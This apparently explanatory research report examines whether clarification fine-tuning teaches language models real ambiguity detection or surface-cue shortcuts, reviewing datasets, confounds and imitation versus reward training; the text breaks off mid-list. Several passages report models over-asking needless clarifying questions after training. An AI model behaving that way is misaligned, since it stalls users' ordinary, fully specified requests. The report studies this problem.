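# Does clarification training teach language models to detect ambiguity or to match surface cues?

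## How language models are trained to ask for clarification

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, then turn it into an assistant by training it on examples of instructions followed by good responses. Nearly all of these examples pair a complete instruction with an answer, so the assistant tends to answer even when a request leaves out necessary information. *ClarifyCoder* (Wu, Khaku and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that leading code-writing models wrote code without asking any questions in over 63% of ambiguous scenarios.

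One remedy is clarification fine-tuning, which further trains a language model on examples that show when to ask the user a question and when to answer. Good examples are scarce. The hand-made benchmark that Wu and colleagues build on has 164 problems, far too few to train on, and writing thousands more by hand would cost too much. Researchers therefore mostly create unclear requests by altering clear ones.

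The dispute starts with how the ambiguous training requests are made, which is by damaging clear ones. A model trained on them may learn to notice when a request has several readings that the context has not ruled out. Or it may learn to ask whenever it sees signs of that damage, such as short length or a missing noun. The two kinds of model could behave identically on the training data.

### The recipe

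Suppose an assistant can reserve restaurant tables, and a user types "Book a table for four at Marino's on Station Road this Friday at 7.30 pm." This request is typical of the raw material for clarification training because it contains everything the booking system needs. A researcher then instructs a second language model to make the request unclear.

A degraded prompt is a training example made by deleting, blurring or contradicting part of a clear request. Deleting the party size, for example, leaves "Book a table at Marino's on Station Road this Friday at 7.30 pm". Blurring makes a detail vague, so that "7.30 pm" becomes "in the evening". Contradicting adds a detail that conflicts with another, so that the user asks for a table for four and then mentions that six people are coming.

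*AskToAct* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes the published pipeline closest to this example, built for everyday tool requests such as ordering food or a ride. The pipeline starts from a request and the software calls that fulfil it. Each call has parameters, such as the dish or the ride company, and GPT-4 either removes some of their values from the request or replaces them with something vaguer. The pipeline stores each removed value as the correct answer to a clarifying question that will be written later. It also compares each original value with its replacement and discards the example if the two are too similar in meaning. This is reasonable quality control, but it also leaves the dataset with mostly conspicuous changes.

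The second model then writes the clarifying question, which for the booking is "How many people is the table for?" This is easy because it has been told that "four" was removed, information the model in training will not have. Zhang and colleagues next simulate the rest of the conversation, in which a user supplies the missing value, the assistant confirms it, and the dialogue ends with the correct tool call.

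The mixture also needs unaltered requests, for which the target response is to make the booking. These "do not ask" examples are meant to keep the model from asking for clarification on every request, and their share can be small. In Zhang and colleagues' data, 296 of 3,684 requests (about 8%) are fully specified. Some datasets also include hard negatives, which are clear requests that look ambiguous.

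Fine-tuning on the mixture is ordinary next-word training. For a prompt *p* and a target response *a*, made up of word fragments *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to reduce

L = −Σₜ log P(*a*ₜ | *a*₁ … *a*ₜ₋₁, *p*)

Minimizing L trains the model to give high probability to each fragment of the target, given the prompt and the fragments before it. In the booking example, *a* is the question about party size when *p* is the spoiled request, and the booking when *p* is the intact request. The formula doesn't refer to ambiguity, so any internal rule that predicts a question for the spoiled request and a booking for the intact one will lower L.

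In the coding assistant from *Curiosity by Design* (2025), a classifier judges whether a request is underspecified and, if so, a second small model writes the question. The second model was trained on 9,969 pairs of requests and clarifications generated by GPT-4o-mini. *When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) also uses a model to remove information from requests, but trains by reward instead of imitation. The model that removes the information also returns a checklist of what it removed, which a judge later uses to check whether a question asks about the missing information.

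### ClarifyCoder as a worked case

Wu and colleagues applied this method to programming. They started with APPS, a collection of 10,000 coding problems from competition and practice sites, with descriptions that average 293 words. Google's Gemini rewrote the problems in three ways, to make them ambiguous, incomplete or inconsistent. The researchers then gave Gemini both versions and had it write clarifying questions, phrased as if it had never seen the original. This produced 29,896 training examples, roughly 10,000 of each kind.

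Let R be the requirements that the problem states, H the set of all programs that satisfy R, and H* the set of programs the user would accept. The table formally defines each of the three kinds, gives an equivalent booking example, and shows the share of test problems on which the underlying model, the seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek Coder, asked a question before and after the training.

| Kind of damage | Definition | Booking equivalent | Asked before | Asked after |
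|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | H* is only part of H: a program can meet every stated requirement and still be wrong | "Marino's", in a town with two of them | 15.24% | 62.80% |
| Incomplete | A requirement is missing from R, and adding it would narrow H to H* | No party size | 51.22% | 76.22% |
| Inconsistent | H is empty: no program can meet all the requirements | A table for four, for six people | 1.83% | 48.78% |

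Wu and colleagues point out that every incomplete problem is also ambiguous by these definitions, so the first two rows overlap. The definition of ambiguity is also so broad that, taken strictly, it would make nearly every request a candidate for a question. One of their examples of a missing requirement is a limit on the program's running time, and almost any request leaves out something similar.

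Wu and colleagues checked their synthetic data by measuring perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text poorly. The rewritten problems scored 26.10 and the clarifying questions 17.64. (The paper reports this gap as 54%, but the two figures give about 48%.) Entropy, a related measure of unpredictability, was 4.06 for the problems and 3.47 for the questions. These differences don't confirm Wu and colleagues' conclusion that the rewriting injected ambiguity, because a competition problem full of constraints and variable names is probably harder to predict than a polite question even before it is rewritten. The paper doesn't compare the rewritten problems with their originals, which would bear on the claim. Two of the authors checked 100 items by hand, but those were the trained model's responses. The paper doesn't report that anyone read the rewritten problems to see whether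 they had more than one sensible interpretation.

Across all test problems, the rate of asking rose from 24.12% to 57.42%, and to 63.61% in a version that computed the loss on the question alone (the version in the table). In that version, the share of responses that an automatic judge counted as good questions also rose, from 21.29% to 51.93%. These increases are large, but it is harder to say what changed in the model, because every problem in this test is a damaged one. Wu and colleagues had also reworded some of the test problems after finding that the original alterations were too slight to make a model ask.

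The asking rate also depends on the composition of the training data. The highest rates came from fine-tuning on degraded problems alone, with no "do not ask" examples. When 20% of the training problems were degraded and the rest were intact, the rate was 43.35%. A model that had only become readier to ask would also score well on a test where asking is always right. The trained model still solved 73.01% of the intact problems in HumanEval, a standard coding test, compared with 73.62% before training, which suggests it had not started to answer every coding prompt with a question. But Wu and colleagues do not report how often it asked questions about those intact problems. On the degraded problems, the share of correct programs after the exchange of questions and answers fell from 41.95% to 35.3%.

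### Ambiguity, underspecification and uncertainty

Three things get run together in this literature, and the argument over what models learn depends on keeping them apart.

A request is ambiguous if, in its context, it has two or more plausible readings that call for different responses. "Book Marino's for Friday" is ambiguous if there is a Marino's on Station Road and another by the harbour. Requiring that the responses differ excludes the trivial cases that the ClarifyCoder definition includes, such as a request for a table that doesn't specify which waiter should serve it.

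A request is underspecified if it lacks information needed to carry it out, whether or not its wording looks incomplete. The spoiled booking is visibly underspecified because it gives no party size. The original booking looks complete because it gives the street, day and time, but it is also underspecified if Marino's requires a phone number for reservations. Underspecified requests are often ambiguous too, since a missing detail can leave several readings open. The booking without a phone number is underspecified but not ambiguous, because everyone agrees what the user wants even though the booking can't go through.

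Uncertainty, in contrast, is a state of the model. A model can be sure of a wrong reading. For example, it may book the Station Road branch because that branch appeared more often in its training text, when the user meant the harbour branch. It can also be unsure about a clear question, such as what year Marino's opened. A clarifying question would be useless there because the model lacks the answer. Zhao and colleagues draw a similar distinction. They study which piece of information is missing, whereas research on abstention studies whether a model should answer at all. High confidence doesn't show that a request is clear either. Bihani and Rayz (2024) report in *Learning Shortcuts*, a short survey, that models tend to be overconfident on inputs containing patterns they have learned to rely on, whether or not the prediction is right.

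Ambiguity also depends on context, so it is hard to create by editing a single sentence. *A Small Model Asks Better* (He, Popa and Danilevsky, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks "What are the rewards of this credit card?" just after an assistant has suggested two cards, so the question could refer to either. If the assistant had suggested only one card, the question would have been clear and a request for clarification would have been annoying. In another example, a user who has already said that they work in the Northeast division asks when the services of "this division" are available, a question that looks vague only when read on its own.

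A question can also seem complete but become ambiguous in context. He et al. describe a user asking whether the language that descended from Common Brittonic is still spoken. The wording implies a single language, but the system retrieves passages on three such languages, Welsh, Breton and Cornish. A model cannot recognize this kind of ambiguity from the user's question alone.

### Surface cues and shortcuts

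A surface cue is a feature of the wording, such as length or a missing noun, that a reader can notice without understanding the request. Degraded prompts can contain many such cues. Zhao and colleagues illustrate their method with a medical question about a 65-year-old man with diabetes, hypertension and acute chest pain. The degraded version mentions only "a patient" with chest pain. This removes information that the diagnosis depends on, but it also shortens the question from 27 words to 14, so a rule that counts words would catch the change.

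In an example that Wu and colleagues chose to showcase ClarifyCoder, the task description says that a function returns True if a list has two distinct elements "that", and ends before giving the condition the elements must meet. ClarifyCoder correctly flagged that the description seemed incomplete, but its question was what the function should return if the list has two distinct elements, which the description had already stated. One example proves very little, but it shows that a model can ask for clarification at the right moment without identifying what is unclear.

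A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a surface cue and works only where the cue and the right answer go together. In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved, because it had learned position and ignored shape. Geirhos and colleagues stress that a test set drawn from the same source as the training data cannot reveal this, since a network could do well on it using either position or shape. Likewise, if a clarification model's test prompts were damaged by the same pipeline as its training prompts, the test cannot show whether the model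 detects ambiguity or matches surface cues.

Much of the early evidence on language comes from natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for the main datasets. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, which should make the task impossible. It got 67.0% right on SNLI, one of these datasets, where always guessing the most common label gets 34.3%. The hypotheses themselves contained cues to the label. Words like "nobody" and "never" signalled a contradiction, and hypotheses that followed from the premise tended to be short, apparently because workers often made them by deleting words from it. Much of the data in clarification datasets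 is also made by deleting words.

A classifier's success without the premise shows that a shortcut exists, but not whether stronger models use it. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested this in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. They suspected that models predict that a hypothesis follows whenever the premise contains all its words, so they built pairs where this rule gives the wrong answer. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor". BERT, then a leading model, scored 84% on the standard test. On three sets of pairs built to defeat the rule and two narrower versions of it, BERT scored 16%, 4% and 16%, where guessing would give 50%. McCoy and colleagues explain that when a crude rule is usually right, learning a better one does little to reduce the training loss. Adding 30,000 examples like the test pairs to the training data raised BERT's score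 to nearly 100%, so the failure was largely due to the data. But when they left some sentence types out of the added examples, BERT sometimes still failed completely on those types.

These traces also appear in text written by language models, which now write most clarification data. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a BERT classifier trained on human-written hypotheses without their premises got 72% on other human-written hypotheses and 88% on ones written by GPT-4, so the labels were easier to guess from the machine-written text. In *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, Song, Li and colleagues (2024) survey studies in which models pick up rules from a few examples in the prompt. They find shortcuts based on particular words, word overlap, position and writing style, and larger models are often more prone to them. They add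 that research on shortcuts from instruction tuning, which is closer to clarification fine-tuning, is still scarce.

A clarification model could therefore learn a shortcut, but this does not show that any model has. A good score on more data of the same kind cannot settle the question. This report uses a behavioural standard to distinguish the two explanations. A model detects ambiguity if its decision to ask changes when the plausible interpretations change, and stays the same when only the wording changes.

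If a user writes "Book a table for four at Marino's this Friday at 7.30 pm" in a town with one Marino's, the assistant should simply book. If the town also has a second branch by the harbour, and nothing in the conversation indicates which one the user means, the assistant should ask, even though the message is identical. In the town with one Marino's, the assistant should still book if the message is "Marino's Fri 7.30pm, 4 ppl", even though it is short, has no verb, and looks like the output of a pipeline that damages requests.

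## The case that training teaches surface cues

McCoy and colleagues argued that once a crude rule is usually right, a natural language inference model gains little in training by learning a better one. The case that training teaches surface cues applies this point to clarification. It rests on what clarification training rewards, and doesn't assume that language models are incapable of learning to detect ambiguity.

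In the booking example, the first few fragments of the target response show whether it is a question or a booking. The full request has fifteen words and the version without the party size has thirteen, so the model could predict those fragments correctly with the rule "ask if the request has fewer than fifteen words." That rule would not predict the rest of the question, which could be "How many people is the table for?" or "What time would you like?" depending on which detail is missing, so the model also has to learn to identify that detail.

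A model could produce that behaviour with a checklist, without comprehending the request. Restaurant bookings need a party size, a day and a time, so the model can look for each and ask about whichever is missing. This is a better rule than counting words, and it would handle every deletion in the training data. It would still miss the ambiguity created by the second Marino's by the harbour, because the request contains every item on the list.

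*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) describes two ways the later stages of training can teach a model the wrong lesson. In the first, "feature ambiguity", the correct responses share a pattern unrelated to why they are correct. If most correct answers about a document happen to include an irrelevant date, a model may learn to insert dates. In the second, "distributional narrowness", the examples cover too little of the task. A model trained only on sums with answers between 1 and 5 may learn to guess within that range. Clarification data is open to both problems. Requests with missing information are regularly shorter or more vaguely worded, and the data contains only the kinds of ambiguity that the pipeline can produce.

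### The marks that damage leaves

The table lists the most likely cues, how each one gets into the data, and a clear request that would mislead a model relying on it.

| Cue | How it arises | A clear request with the same cue |
|---|---|---|
| Short length | Deletion removes words and adds none | "Marino's Fri 7.30pm, 4 ppl" |
| Missing name | Deletion or blurring leaves "the", "that" or "it" where a name stood | "Book it for four on Friday at 7.30", after the user has named the restaurant |
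| Vague wording | Blurring swaps a value for a broader one | "Any time in the evening is fine" |
| Two values for one detail | Contradiction adds a second value | "A table for four, sorry, six" |
| Broken grammar | The cut falls in the middle of a phrase | "Marino's Friday 7.30 table four" |
| A rewriting model's style | One model rewrites the unclear requests and leaves the clear ones alone | A complete request that the user has polished with a chatbot |

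A missing name can be a very strong cue that a question is ambiguous. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, built a test set by having GPT-4o make trivia questions ambiguous. "What is Uma Thurman's middle name?" became "What is the middle name?", "Who directed Back to the Future?" became "Who directed that movie?", and "In which year was CNN founded?" became "When was it founded?" Each rewrite removed the question's only name. A model that asked for clarification whenever a question contained no name would handle all six versions correctly, but it would answer "What is the capital of Georgia?" without checking whether the user meant the country or the American state.

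Quality control can strengthen such cues. Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o check its own rewrites, dropped any it did not judge ambiguous, and then reviewed the rest themselves. Like the similarity filter in AskToAct, this check also tends to remove subtle rewrites, which would be the most useful for teaching a model not to rely on wording.

Length is a harder case because it may also be informative outside the training data. *Towards Asking Clarification Questions for Information Seeking on Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2023) found that a system that asks clarifying questions had a larger advantage over the best competing system on shorter requests, and conjectured that short requests usually contain more ambiguity. If so, people would also be right to treat brevity as a hint. But ordinary testing would then have trouble revealing that a model relies on length, since the model would go wrong only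 on short requests that are clear and long ones that are ambiguous.

### Style and source

The problem in the last row of the table persists even when the rewriting is skilful. When a developer mixes rewrites like the ones in ClarifyCoder with untouched originals, whether Gemini wrote the text becomes a good predictor of whether the model should ask a question.

Language models can be sensitive to wording that should not matter. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested several models on natural language inference after altering the text in ways meant to leave the right answer unchanged. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% on the standard pairs to 70.0% when a style-transfer program put the premises into biblical English, and to 54.3% when the researchers added a truism such as "and green is not red" to the hypotheses. The biblical rewriting may have lost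 some of the meaning, but adding a truism can't change whether one sentence follows from another. These were older models that were given instructions but no task-specific training, so the experiment shows a general weakness, not an effect of fine-tuning.

*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) comes closer, because it introduces the bias during fine-tuning. The researchers used synthetic facts about people, made the phrasing of a question correlate with an attribute such as profession, and tried to detect the model's false answers by their perplexity. Detection was nearly perfect when phrasing and profession were unrelated, and collapsed as the correlation grew. The model had apparently learned to treat the phrasing as information about the person, so perplexity could no longer distinguish some of its false answers from true ones. The paper also warns that a model relying on the phrasing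 might reject too many questions or too few. A clarification model has to make a similar decision from similar data, although it decides whether to ask about a question rather than whether to reject it.

Features other than style can also show where an example came from. In ClariEdge, the dataset behind A Small Model Asks Better, He and colleagues took 2,000 easy clear questions from existing conversations. Annotators or a language model wrote the 1,071 ambiguous questions and added them to the end of conversations that had originally continued differently. For the annotators' questions, the team also retrieved supporting passages by two methods, one chosen to bring in more possible interpretations. A model might therefore separate many of the ambiguous examples from the clear ones by how badly the last question fits the conversation, or by an unusual set of passages.

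He and colleagues address part of this problem with 821 hard negatives. They asked a language model for ambiguous questions, and human reviewers relabeled as "clear" the ones that the conversation had already resolved. These questions come from the same generator as many of the ambiguous ones, so a model cannot use the generator's style to tell them apart. The set also includes terse questions such as "Price?", which is clear when the user wants the price of everything under discussion. He and colleagues report that accuracy on borderline cases drops sharply without the hard negatives. But none of the hard negatives include retrieved documents, and among the examples that do, ambiguous and clear questions still come from different sources.

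### Ambiguity that shows in the wording

Degraded prompts usually look incomplete, but many naturally ambiguous requests do not. Lee and colleagues built a dataset, QuireQA, that separates the two. They define a question as ambiguous if its valid answers can't all be true under a single interpretation. "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous because Tbilisi and Atlanta conflict. "Where is the Colosseum?" is not, because the possible answers Rome, Italy and Europe all describe the same place.

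Each of the 4,703 questions has one of four labels. "Surface-detectable" ambiguity is visible in the wording, as in "what is the", "who sings this" or the random string "iuuui". "Knowledge-dependent" ambiguity occurs in well-formed questions such as the one about Georgia. Unambiguous questions are either closed, with a fixed answer or set of answers, or open, such as a request for advice on organizing a desk.

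ARCHIVE, the detection system that Lee and colleagues trained on this data, handles the two kinds of ambiguity in separate stages:

1. An encoder, a model that turns text into a list of numbers, reads the question. The encoder stays frozen, and the researchers train only a linear classifier on its output. If the classifier's estimated probability of surface-detectable ambiguity passes a threshold, the process ends there.
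2. Otherwise, a language model proposes ten candidate answers (with repeats if it can't find ten). An inference model estimates for every pair whether one answer implies, contradicts or is neutral towards the other. A small network then combines this grid of comparisons with the encoded question and picks one of the three remaining labels.

The paper reports F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flags that are correct) with recall (the share of questions needing a flag that get one). On surface-detectable ambiguity, ARCHIVE scored 99.7 with one language model in the second stage and 99.8 with another. On knowledge-dependent ambiguity, it scored only 61.9 and 65.9, although the second stage could use relevant passages for many of the questions.

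ARCHIVE is a classifier, not an assistant trained to ask questions, so these scores don't measure the effect of clarification fine-tuning. They do show that a linear rule on top of a fixed encoding is nearly enough to detect ambiguity that shows in the wording, and that ambiguity that doesn't is hard to detect even for a system designed to compare possible answers. A model trained mainly on degraded prompts could therefore score very well while learning very little that helps with cases like Georgia.

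In one variant, the researchers removed the grid of comparisons and left only the encoded question. The average F1 over the four labels fell from 85.6 to 80.7, so the model could achieve most of the score without checking whether any answers conflict. This result alone does not show that the model relied on a shortcut, because an encoding can carry meaning as well as wording.

### What the source alone gives away

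QuireQA draws on four sources, and a question's label depends heavily on its source. Of the 1,611 queries from ORCAS, a log of web searches, 1,512 carry the surface-detectable label. No question from the other three sources carries it.

Consider a detector that understood nothing about ambiguity and could only recognize a query from the search log. If it flagged all of them, its recall would be 1, its precision would be 1,512/1,611 = 0.939, and its F1 would be

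2 × 0.939 × 1 / (0.939 + 1) ≈ 0.968

or 96.8 on the scale that Lee and colleagues use. The effect on the training loss is just as large. The first-stage classifier pays −log *p* for each surface-detectable question and −log(1 − *p*) for every other question, where *p* is the probability it assigns to the surface-detectable label. With no information about a question, the lowest average loss it could reach on the whole dataset is about 0.628, using natural logarithms. Knowing the source would cut that to 0.079. A single fact unrelated to ambiguity could thus remove 87% of the loss, leaving 13% to reward anything more sophisticated.

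The source may not be hard to recognize either. In the paper's printed examples, the search queries are in lower case without question marks, while the questions from the other sources have both capitals and question marks.

The same calculation works for all four labels. A detector could give every question the most common label for its source. The table compares that detector's scores, calculated from the counts for the whole dataset, with the test scores Lee and colleagues report for ARCHIVE with each of the two language models.

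| Label | Source that would receive it | F1 from source alone | ARCHIVE's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface-detectable ambiguity | ORCAS, web searches | 96.8 | 99.7 and 99.8 |
| Knowledge-dependent ambiguity | AmbER, questions about people and things that share a name | 55.8 | 61.9 and 65.9 |
| Closed, unambiguous | AmbigNQ, factual questions | 79.9 | 80.7 and 81.7 |
| Open, unambiguous | Dolly-15K, instructions written by people | 94.4 | 92.3 and 94.8 |
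| Average | | 81.7 | 84.6 and 85.6 |

This arithmetic shows that ARCHIVE could use the confound, but not that it does, and some evidence suggests it doesn't. A test set of 471 questions should contain about ten search queries without the surface-detectable label. The source rule would get all ten wrong, but ARCHIVE's F1 of 99.7 leaves room for about one mistake, so it must be separating most of them by something else. Qwen2.5-14B, one of the language models, also scored 96.2 on surface-detectable ambiguity with no training on the dataset, given only a description of the four labels and one example of each, so this kind of ambiguity seems to be easy to detect anyway.

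Search queries that look damaged but aren't would make a fairer test, and Lee and colleagues had thousands of them. They searched 10.4 million queries for simple text patterns, such as ending in "the" or containing an unexplained "this", and found about 124,000 matches. They checked 6,336 of the matches by hand and confirmed only 1,511, or 24%, as surface-detectable ambiguity. One false match, "what kind of word is and", looks unfinished but is a complete question about the word "and". Lee and colleagues write that they relabelled rejected matches instead of discarding them, but the finished dataset has only 99 search queries with a label other than surface-detectable ambiguity.

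If all 4,825 rejected matches had stayed in the dataset, a detector that flagged every match would have had a precision of 0.24 and an F1 of about 38.5. The patterns were deliberately loose, so a more careful set of patterns would do better. Even so, the apparent value of a surface cue depends heavily on which clear examples a dataset includes.

Even carefully constructed datasets can contain surface cues. Lee and colleagues kept the AmbER questions similar in form so that phrasing would not reveal the label. The ambiguous questions give only a shared name, as in "What does Billy Preston play?", which could refer to a musician or a basketball player. For the clear questions, they prompted GPT-4o to add the smallest description that identifies the person, such as "the musician". The description resolves the ambiguity, but it is also a surface cue. A model could learn that a name with an occupation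 beside it is clear and a bare name is not, without knowing whether anyone else has the name. It would then ask for clarification even when a bare name is clear, as with Marie Curie.

### When damage leaves the answer intact

Mechanical deletion may also produce wrong labels, because the label records what the pipeline did to an example, and nobody has necessarily checked the result. If a user has mentioned earlier that "the four of us" are going out on Friday, deleting "for four" from the booking request removes nothing the assistant needs, but the pipeline would still label the request as needing a question.

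In *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 questions about short passages and deleted every sentence that overlapped with the annotated evidence for the answer. They acknowledge that a damaged passage may still contain enough information, and that their label therefore records "the construction, not verified unanswerability". Three groups of models answered between 87% and 92% of the questions correctly from the intact passages, and between 31% and 36% from the damaged ones. Some of the correct answers from damaged passages were probably lucky guesses, so a third is not an estimate of the share of wrong labels, but the results mean that nobody can assume the share is negligible.

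Errors of this kind add noise, but they also favour the shortcut. Suppose that a fifth of the damaged requests in a training set remained clear. A model that detected damage would agree with every label, while the loss would penalize a model that detected ambiguity each time it correctly answered one of the clear requests. Training would then push that model towards over-asking, and more data from the same pipeline would only strengthen the push.

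The problem remains when a language model does the work. ClariEdge has hard negatives because Mistral-Large-3, when asked for ambiguous questions, produced hundreds that human reviewers judged clear. Without that review, the pipeline would have taught a model to ask for clarification on all of them. Even the reviewers' judgements are less certain near the boundary between clear and ambiguous questions. When two of the researchers independently labelled 80 examples from ClariEdge, they disagreed on four, all hard negatives.

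Natural data also has labelling problems. When Lee and colleagues applied their definition to 1,679 questions from AmbigNQ, they changed 206 labels from ambiguous to unambiguous and 15 in the other direction. Most of these changes reflect a difference in definition rather than carelessness. For example, AmbigNQ labels "Where is the oldest bristlecone pine tree located?" as ambiguous because the answer could be a peak, a state or a country, whereas Lee and colleagues consider it unambiguous. But these disagreements have no obvious connection to missing words, so they are less likely to reward a model for spotting damaged questions.

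Vashurin and colleagues also compared damaged and natural inputs. They measured how well a model's uncertainty separates underspecified inputs from complete ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Total uncertainty about the answer, which involves no reasoning about what the user might have meant, scored 0.73 to 0.78 on the damaged passages but 0.49 to 0.50 on naturally ambiguous questions from AmbigQA. A measure based on generated clarifications did better on the natural questions, at 0.60 to 0.67, but still scored higher on the damaged passages, at 0.77 to 0.79.

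None of these models had learned to ask for clarification, and the two tasks differ in more than where the ambiguity comes from. The models could read the answers to the intact passage questions, but they had to recall the answers to the AmbigQA questions from memory, and they got at most 36% of the clear ones right. When a model is unsure of nearly everything, its uncertainty is a poor signal of ambiguity. The comparison is still a reason to distrust success on damaged inputs, because a crude measure that worked well on them was useless on the natural questions.

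### Cues in the data and cues in use

One objection is that this evidence concerns datasets, and a cue can predict the label without the model relying on it. This is particularly likely when the model has already learned a lot about language and can pick up a better rule with little extra training. The same dispute arose over classifiers that predicted inference labels from the hypothesis alone. *UNMASK* (2026), a study of shortcuts in text classifiers, cites a paper on such classifiers whose title summarizes the objection: "Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't".

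To answer this objection, researchers would have to test a model fine-tuned for clarification on requests that differ in a cue but not in meaning. Literature searches found no study that measures how much such a model relies on length or missing nouns. The nearest substitute is the ClariEdge result, which suggests that a model's behaviour on borderline requests depends on whether its training included hard negatives, which are clear requests that look ambiguous. But removing the hard negatives removes the examples with pronouns, terse questions and comparisons all at once, so the result can't show which of these cues, if any, the model had been using.

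## The case that training teaches a usable skill

A more hopeful view is that poor results come from poor objectives and poor data, so shortcuts in the data are a reason to change the training. A model trained to copy example questions can do well without working out what a request leaves open. Rewarding it for what its questions achieve is more likely to teach that skill, because a question about the wrong detail earns no reward.

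### What each kind of training penalises

In the earlier example, a user asks for a table at Marino's in a town with two branches, and the target response is "Which branch?" The imitation loss measures only how far the model's response is from that target, not the consequences of the response. Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, point out that such a loss counts an unneeded question and a wrong answer alike as mismatches.

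Many assistants also go through preference training, in which people compare two responses and the model learns to favour the one they prefer. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this discourages clarification, because annotators judge only the next response. A complete answer based on a guess can look better than a question, which gives the user nothing yet. Their alternative is to let the conversation continue before anyone judges it:

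1. The model proposes several clarifying questions and one direct answer.
2. Simulated users, each of whom wants a different answer, reply to each question.
3. The model gives each user a final answer based on that user's reply.
4. Each of the original responses gets a score, (1/k) Σᵢ EM(ŷᵢ, yᵢ). Here k is the number of users, and EM is 1 if the final answer ŷᵢ matches the answer yᵢ that user i wanted, and 0 otherwise. If a question and the direct answer tie, the direct answer wins.

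Reinforcement learning can use the outcome directly. The model tries out responses, each earns a number, and training makes the better-paid ones more likely. In Khebour and Krishnaswamy's version, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one loses 1, and each question costs 0.1. The average reward is therefore

r = (2 × accuracy − 1) − 0.1 × (average number of questions)

The table applies both schemes to the booking, assuming that half of the users want each branch when there are two.

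| Branches in town | What the assistant does | Share of users satisfied | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Books Station Road | 0.5 | 0 |
| Two | Asks which branch, then books it | 1 | 0.9 |
| Two | Asks about a high chair, then books Station Road | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| One | Books | 1 | 1 |
| One | Asks which branch, then books | 1 | 0.9 |

When the town has two branches, the best response under both schemes is to ask which one the user means. When it has one branch, the best response is to book, which under the preference scheme is because booking wins the tie. The user's message is the same in both towns, so no rule based on its wording could get both right. Booking beats the question about the high chair without needing a tie-break, although imitation might give that question partial credit just for being a question.

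Preferences record only the order of the responses, so a question ranks above a direct answer whether it satisfies every user or only slightly more users than a guess would. Rewards also record the size of the difference, which sets a threshold for asking. If a booking would be right with probability *p*, the expected reward is 2*p* − 1 for booking and 0.9 for asking a question that settles the matter, so the assistant should ask when *p* is below 0.95. Raising the penalty for each question to 0.5 would lower that threshold to 0.75, whereas imitation has no such penalty to adjust.

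But a reward can only penalise a shortcut on cases where the shortcut fails. If every request with two possible branches in the training data was also short, a model could earn the full reward by counting words.

### Reward against imitation

Zhao and colleagues compared training by imitation with training by reward, using data from the same pipeline. Their benchmark, AskBench, includes 400 degraded questions from tests of mathematics, medicine, science and general reasoning. A second set of 400 keeps every detail but adds confident false claims that the model should correct. Each conversation lasts at most three turns. A larger language model decides whether each reply is a question or an answer, marks the final answer, and plays the user, revealing only what the tested model asks for.

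For degraded questions, the reward depends on the checklist of removed details:

| Turn | Response | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before the last | Gives a final answer | −2.0 |
| Before the last | Asks about nothing on the checklist | −0.8 |
| Before the last | Asks about some of the checklist | 0.8 |
| Before the last | Asks about all of it | 1.0 |
| Last | Answers correctly | 1.0 |
| Last | Answers wrongly | −1.0 |
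| Last | Is still asking | −2.0 |

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a seven-billion-parameter model. The next table compares the results on degraded questions, along with scores on HealthBench, a test made up of health conversations.

| Model | Correct final answers | Obtained every missing detail before answering | Asked a needless follow-up | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.2% | 21.4% | 0.3% | 0.526 |
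| After imitation | 42.5% | 57.9% | 11.1% | 0.247 |
| After reward training | 61.5% | 67.9% | 3.0% | 0.606 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, for comparison | 56.7% | 12.4% | 0.0% | 0.649 |

This is what we would expect if training teaches a usable skill. Imitation training taught the model to ask many more questions, but the model also kept asking after it had all the information it needed, and its HealthBench score fell by more than half. Reward training did better than imitation training on every measure.

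The rise in correct answers is hard to interpret, though, because the model also became much better at answering complete questions. Its score on the intact medical questions rose from 65.3% to 93.6%. A sister model, trained on the false claims, reached 99.2%, above Gemini's 94.3%, a surprising result for a model of this size. The share of conversations in which the model obtained every missing detail is a better measure of asking, since it doesn't depend on whether the model then solves the problem.

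That measure relies on the same judge that supplied the rewards. When Zhao and colleagues rescored 50 conversations with two other judges, each pair of judges agreed on whether the final answer was correct in 96% to 98% of cases. On the earlier turns, where the judge decides which missing details a question targets, exact agreement was only 60% to 80%. The main ranking of the models stayed the same with a different judge.

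Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, measured success with software tests. They trained CLARITI, an eight-billion-parameter model, to question the person who reported a bug before a separate coding agent tries to fix it. To estimate which information matters most, they first had GPT-5 rewrite real bug reports to leave out certain kinds of information. Across 700 rewritten reports, the agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. They then used Shapley values, which divide credit among contributing factors, to estimate how much each kind of information contributed. Information about the error itself, such as the error message, had the highest estimate, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

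Rewarding CLARITI for actual fixes would have required a full run of the coding agent for every set of questions it tried. Vijayvargiya and colleagues instead averaged four scores from a judge model:

- the share of questions that the report does not already answer;
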